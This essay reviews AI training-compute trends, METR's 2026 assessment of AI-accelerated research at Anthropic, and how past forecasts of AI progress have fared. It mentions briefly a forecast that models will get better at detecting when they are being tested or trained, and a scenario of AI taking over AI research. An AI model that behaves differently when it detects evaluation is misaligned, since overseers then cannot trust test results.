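On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate how much compute its models take. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took far less. His statement covered models that had advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan, who had worked with McCandlish on the 2020 scaling laws, made the same disclosure in his essay on loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

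The limit of 1e26 FLOP is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In the earlier example using Chinchilla's formula, a fivefold increase in compute, divided evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss from 1.83 to 1.80. Compute increased 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Unless the estimate for GPT-4 is badly wrong, most of the improvement in these Claude models must have come from better methods, better data and reasoning training.

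Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models, such as Mythos Preview or Fable 5.2, are the most likely ones. The figure also covers only a single training run. Kaplan stresses that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and Anthropic also needs it for experiments, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning. He names reinforcement learning separately, so it isn't clear how much of that compute the 1e26 figure includes. A company could use many times that amount of compute to find a good training recipe and then train the finished model with relatively little.

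Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier in the future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP. Both men were making a point about regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 1e25. Both men have a stake in this argument, which is a reason for some caution about the forecast, but less about the disclosure, because a regulator could check it.

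### How much better methods add

Researchers often measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, it is equivalent to having three times the compute. A threefold gain each year compounds to 3^3.5, or about 47, over the three and a half years from GPT-4's release to September 2026. Multiplying this by the fivefold increase in actual compute gives an "effective compute" of about 230 times GPT-4's.

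| Assumed gain per year | Gain from methods over 3.5 years | Effective compute relative to GPT-4, with five times the actual compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 times | 57 times |
| 3 times | 47 times | 230 times |
| 4 times | 128 times | 640 times |

At the threefold rate, better methods account for about 70% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and actual compute for at most 30%. These figures do not include reasoning training as a separate gain.

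The yearly rate is very uncertain, and the table shows how much it matters. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the fall in training costs at "maybe ~4x/year," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. But a fall in cost includes cheaper chips as well as better methods, so the fall from better methods alone would be smaller.

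The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives a lower figure. The record is now under two minutes. METR (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that by some measures efficiency has improved 700-fold since GPT-2. That is about 2.4 times a year over the seven and a half years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Methods from the contest, including an optimizer called Muon, have spread to larger models, but nobody knows how much of the 700-fold gain would carry over to models a thousand times larger.

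Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which models are compared. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result." Anyone who measures progress from such a model will find an enormous efficiency gain a year later, partly because the original model was so inefficient.

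There is also no reason for the rate to stay constant. OpenAI's base models barely improved for almost three years and then improved quickly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says it is conceivable that AI systems will produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they did in mathematics. If that happened, an average over past years would be a poor guide to future progress.

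### Limits on chips, power, money and text

Epoch AI published the most thorough study of physical limits in August 2024. It concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's and a similar step to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Its central estimates for the separate limits were:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
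|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2e29 FLOP | about 10,000 |
| Chip production | 9e29 FLOP | about 40,000 |
| Training data | 2e30 FLOP | about 100,000 |

Power is the tightest of these limits, even though the estimate assumes a developer can spread the training run over several regions. The ranges are wide, and for power alone the high estimate is 100 times the low one.

Whether anyone reaches Epoch AI's limit of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 depends on how soon the next hundredfold increase in training compute comes. Releasing a model with a hundred times more compute every two years would require computing power to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth, which he calls ambitious but possibly feasible. If the first run of 1e27 FLOP happens in 2027, as he expected, fivefold growth gives about 1.3e29 FLOP in 2030,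 a little below the limit. If that run happened in early 2026, growth of about fourfold a year would be enough to reach the limit by 2030.

Companies have kept investing heavily so far. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centers, Alphabet raised its investment plans to $85 billion, and OpenAI signed deals that could commit it to more than $1 trillion. A run of 2e29 FLOP would require hundreds of billions in investment, which companies can pay for only if their revenue or their investors' patience keeps growing. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Eightfold annual growth would easily support fivefold growth in computing power, but it can't last for many years because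 it would multiply revenue by more than 4,000 in four years.

Text is less of a limit than people feared in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is probably enough for a training set of 130 trillion tokens, ten times the size reported for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, three passes over 300 trillion tokens are worth about 860 trillion new ones, so repetition could make up the shortfall. This assumes that one company can obtain nearly all the text and that most of it is worth training on. Synthetic data may also help. Text is unlikely to limit runs under 1e26 FLOP, for which about 18 trillion tokens would be enough.

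The best recent evidence on these limits, though also the hardest to check, comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold back progress in the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

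Projections of chips and power leave out companies' decisions to delay training. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

### How long reasoning training can keep growing fast

While reasoning training made up a small part of total training compute, it could grow much faster than these limits allow. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, and released the models only months apart. Josh You argued in 2025 that growth at that pace would have to end once reasoning training used about as much compute as pretraining, because it could then grow only as fast as a company's total computing power.

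R1-Zero's training shows how little room reasoning training had to keep growing quickly. One tenfold increase would raise the model's reinforcement learning from 3.75% of its pretraining compute to 37.5%, and a second would raise it to 375%, so reasoning training would overtake pretraining partway through the second. If total compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a further tenfold increase would take well over a year, where it once took a few months. Late in 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought the fast growth could not continue "for much more than a year," as quoted by Transformer.

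A slowdown would matter because reasoning models had been improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of models without reasoning training, on top of a one-time jump. It cautions that companies changed several things at once, including the length of the models' reasoning, and one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. If rapid growth in a cheap input caused the faster trend, scores should have started to level off in 2026.

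Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index in November, and Anthropic's own scores rose faster than before. This doesn't refute You, who predicted the growth of compute, not of scores. No leading company has published how it divided its compute between the two stages in 2026, so the prediction remains unchecked. Better base models probably account for some of the improvement in scores. Developers have also improved the training itself, and Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. You's argument gives a good reason to expect slower growth in one input, but it was a poor guide to how fast the models would improve.

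### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and data on algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

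The main public evidence of acceleration is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly estimates that AI help with research accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

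Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this makes the work harder to verify but argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster," as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

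The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the internal models make this reading much harder to defend, and that adding newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR notes that the figure might still be too high, because AECI favors tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, some growth rates had risen again just before the assessment ended.

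The 80% share is more doubtful than the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives too little credit to the compute used for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research labor, including work done by AI, doubles while compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling compute as well adds a factor of 1.37, for a total of 2. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have expanded its research compute as its researchers became more productive, since each is of little use without the other. In that case, AI's share of the speedup falls below half.

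This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate input. But Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. And if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra progress.

Evidence from the company's daily work is weaker. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled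 a researcher's output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

AI agents working alone had achieved much less by July. In its NanoGPT study, METR had several models try to speed up the training program and compared their results with the cost of human work. It put that cost very roughly at $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The two weakest models made no real progress, and the better ones beat people only up to a budget of about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of a little over 1%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn, that research was moving faster mainly because AI was helping people rather than working independently. METR saw some signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

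## Forecasts of far more capable models and how they have fared

People began publishing dated forecasts about GPT-4's successors soon after its release, and enough of the dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened. A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and a result that would count as failure. Much of what people predicted in 2023, including the conjecture about a reasoning engine, can't be scored because it lacks at least one of these.

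### Steinhardt's extrapolation to 2030

In June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published one of the earliest detailed forecasts. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) described the large language model he expected to exist in 2030. He measured past rates of improvement and extended them, allowing for possible slowdowns and speedups. He thought people usually forecast by taking the current best model and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

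Steinhardt expected this model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. In machine learning, it would run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction. It would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. He expected physical skills to come more slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari.

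By October 2026, models had met the mathematics forecast by proving several famous conjectures. The forecast about machine-learning research also describes 2026 fairly well, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, or two working days, but Steinhardt did not say in the autonomy forecast how often the model had to succeed.

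He was right about the fields, but progress came sooner than the dates he relied on. He cited a median forecast of 2028 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Another of his forecasts still can't be scored, because leading companies don't publish the figures needed to check it. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as running it for 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, which equals roughly 3,400 years of human thought at about 380 words, or 505 tokens, a minute. Steinhardt predicted 1.8 million years for a model in 2030, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. Training takes three times as many operations per token as running the model, so the training set is a third of the token count in this calculation. His central estimate therefore implies about 160 trillion training tokens, 12 times the number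 reported for GPT-4.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

A year later, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Raw training compute and the efficiency of training methods were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He expected the two together to add three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five. That would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to growing from a preschooler into a smart high-school student.

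He added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling" and which meant removing the obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning productively. A model that could use millions would do four orders of magnitude more thinking. From Jones's board-game experiments, he estimated that this would be worth about three orders of magnitude more pretraining. He guessed that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might be enough to teach a model to plan and to correct its errors.

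This guess was his most impressive success. OpenAI released its preview of o1 three months later, and DeepSeek used less than 4% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. He also expected models to match experts on a graduate-level science test within a generation or two. Specialists scored about 80%, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini reached that score by February 2025.

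Aschenbrenner's forecast of raw compute was less accurate. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from March 2023 would give about 70 times GPT-4's compute by late 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year used less than five times GPT-4's compute. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated his forecast of compute and efficiency as on track, but it relied on an audit from mid-2025 and predates Anthropic's disclosure. If the disclosure is typical, he was roughly right about the amount of progress but attributed too much of it to larger training runs.

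The same scorecard rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. By mid-2026 the best of them were three to six months behind the leading companies' models. His timing on revenue was also off. He predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but *How did Leopold do* (2026) found a rate of at most $60 billion that March. Both evaluations used Claude for much of the research, and picking eight predictions out of a 165-page essay takes judgment.

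The main prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true. No model passed Epoch AI's November 2026 test, which used tasks done by Epoch's own employees. Aschenbrenner had allowed for such a result, warning that progress might stall at "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers."

### OpenAI's forecast of discoveries

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on November 6, 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that AI would make more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond." It based these forecasts on its own research progress and on the growing length of tasks that models could complete.

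Less than a year later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem of analysis that had been open since 1991. This is a significant discovery by ordinary standards, and it came more than 14 months before 2028. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI describes the change as sudden. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and "groundbreaking results" began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

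The early result doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because a forecaster can be confident of a discovery by 2028 and still think it might come sooner. OpenAI also didn't define what counts as a discovery. Its statement mentions materials science, drug development and climate modeling, and the proofs are little evidence about fields where ideas have to be tested in a laboratory. Still, OpenAI was too cautious about its own progress over the next year, even though it had access to unreleased models and a commercial interest in high expectations.

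### Predictions that scaling would fall short

Skeptics often forecast that a model will never do something, and a single counterexample is enough to prove such a forecast wrong. Aschenbrenner lists several of these forecasts in a footnote. According to him, Yann LeCun predicted in 2022 that even "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world, and GPT-4 could do this easily a year later. He adds that GPT-3 overcame the limits Gary Marcus had seen in GPT-2, and that GPT-4 overcame those Marcus had seen in GPT-3. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got an A two months later.

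An opponent chose these examples and paraphrased the claims. LeCun argues more broadly that predicting the next token of text teaches a model too little about how the physical world works. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of this, because OpenAI also trained it on images. It does count against the broad claim that no GPT model, however large, could reason about physical events. A narrower version has some support from *Humanity's First Exam*, where visual perception caused most of the mistakes.

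Marcus's view that scaling brings diminishing returns fits the period from 2023 to 2025 reasonably well if it is applied only to larger base models. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, and users struggled to say what had improved in GPT-4.5. The fall in loss in 2026 counts against this version of his view, although better methods probably explain much of that fall. His view did badly for language models with reasoning training and tools, because their scores kept rising and they went on to prove open conjectures.

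Marcus also predicted that errors would persist, and they have. Before GPT-4's release, the blogger Scott Alexander refused to bet Marcus that the model would be perfect "(as if anything ever is!)", in a passage quoted on the wiki page *GPT-4*. Alexander and Marcus could both be right, since a larger model can fix every error on a published list and still make others.

An older forecast shows why it matters to distinguish scale from other methods. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021), which introduced a benchmark of competition problems, said that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. GPT-3 scored about 5% on the benchmark. A year later, Google's Minerva scored 50%, and by 2024 the best models were above 90%. Minerva reached its score by taking the most common of 64 answers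 to each problem, and later models used better training as well as more compute. Aschenbrenner counts the forecast as a failure of skepticism. The forecast was wrong if it meant that progress would be slow, but its claim about size alone has held up much better.

Some skeptics have changed their minds. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admits that he regarded language models as "fun toys" even after Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But people remember forecasts partly because they turned out strikingly right or wrong. Aschenbrenner's list leaves out skeptics who were correct, and few people reread optimistic essays from 2023 whose forecasts failed.

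### Tournaments and surveys

Organized forecasting avoids much of this selection because the organizers choose the questions in advance and keep every answer. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters," who have excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions.

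Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the probability of AI winning the Olympiad gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

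Individual forecasters also failed to beat a program that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to many of the questions being about quantities that change slowly, so the result is only modest evidence for Steinhardt's method in AI.

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen more progress and did better. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to predict results at the end of 2025. The table gives figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

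| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
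| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. It was far too low on revenue, although the starting figure was already out of date. Half the forecasters expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were not typical members of the public. Those who expected this by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

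The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports a similar record for its author's 2025 forecasts, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The author then predicted a top Epoch Capabilities Index score of 169 for 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, about four months ahead of the forecast at the earlier pace of progress.

### Pace compared with order

If a model's overall progress is easier to predict than the specific abilities it gains, forecasters should predict the pace of progress better than which abilities come first. The record only partly supports this. One-year forecasts have mostly been accurate about pace, but the 2022 tournament predicted far slower progress than occurred, as did OpenAI in late 2025.

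The survey offers a small test of whether forecasters can predict which benchmarks will improve most. Measured from the scores before o3, the median forecast implied that FrontierMath would rise most and Cybench least. Instead, OSWorld rose most and Cybench came second, and the predicted and actual rankings of the four benchmarks scored as percentages have zero correlation. Measured from the scores after o3, the predicted ranking matches the actual one except for two benchmarks with nearly equal forecasts. The second comparison is probably fairer because 275 of 413 participants answered after o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Four benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion.

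Steinhardt predicted the broad order of progress well because he expected the fastest gains where a computer could check the work automatically, which reasoning training also requires. This rule works less well for particular tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* describes agents playing the card game Slay the Spire 2, where a program can easily check who has won. They won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Models have also settled a 1991 conjecture in analysis, a combination of results that few people would have predicted in 2023.

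Forecasters also underestimated an ability that had no obvious score to extrapolate. The median forecast in the survey was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many participants had thought that models could not yet give a non-expert much help in making such a weapon.

### Pachocki's next threshold

Pachocki's forecast of November 2026 is still unresolved, and he cannot name the abilities it concerns. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He assumes that new abilities will keep appearing as loss falls, as they have recently. At a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, a model gives the correct next token an average probability of one half, but there is no reason to expect anything special at that point.

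The loss itself is easier to forecast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, 0.156 a year, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, reaching those levels would take about one and a half to two and a half years. The window could open in early 2027 or in 2028, depending on whether the faster rate lasts.

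The part of the forecast about new abilities will be hard to score. Pachocki doesn't define "transformative," and with so many people testing each new model, someone will almost certainly find a new ability. Reasoning training will also have improved by then. He is more specific in predicting that models will get better at detecting when someone is testing or training them, and researchers already measure this.

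### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project has given more exact dates and changed them often. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Marcus called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

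The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, within that average, the speedup AI gave to research, the quantity most important to the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted value.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, expected somewhat slower progress than the scenario described even when the project published it. After the project updated its model in late December 2025, he moved his own prediction a little later still, to "around 2030," The Independent reported. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also conceded that nobody knows what time horizon such a coder would need, which had been a weak point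 of their model.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

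Their main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They translate this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times, close to 2^0.8. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas | July or September 2027 |
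| Extend researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Several methods use the same few inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. A surprise that large could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. METR would not be surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3 times. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of a doubling, the AI-driven part is below 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

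Others expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. In February 2026, before the acceleration was widely known, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 2033 for artificial general intelligence.

A 2025 expert panel reportedly gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any software engineer and doing years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) objects to the wording of the question. Panelists were asked which of three scenarios would best match reality, so the 23% is not the chance that everything in the rapid scenario will happen. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute agreed to correct this.

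Lifland and colleagues' forecast has a clear deadline, but scoring it will be complicated. It depends on whether a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones, which is hypothetical unless the company acts on that preference. It also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has already postponed its next large pretraining run.
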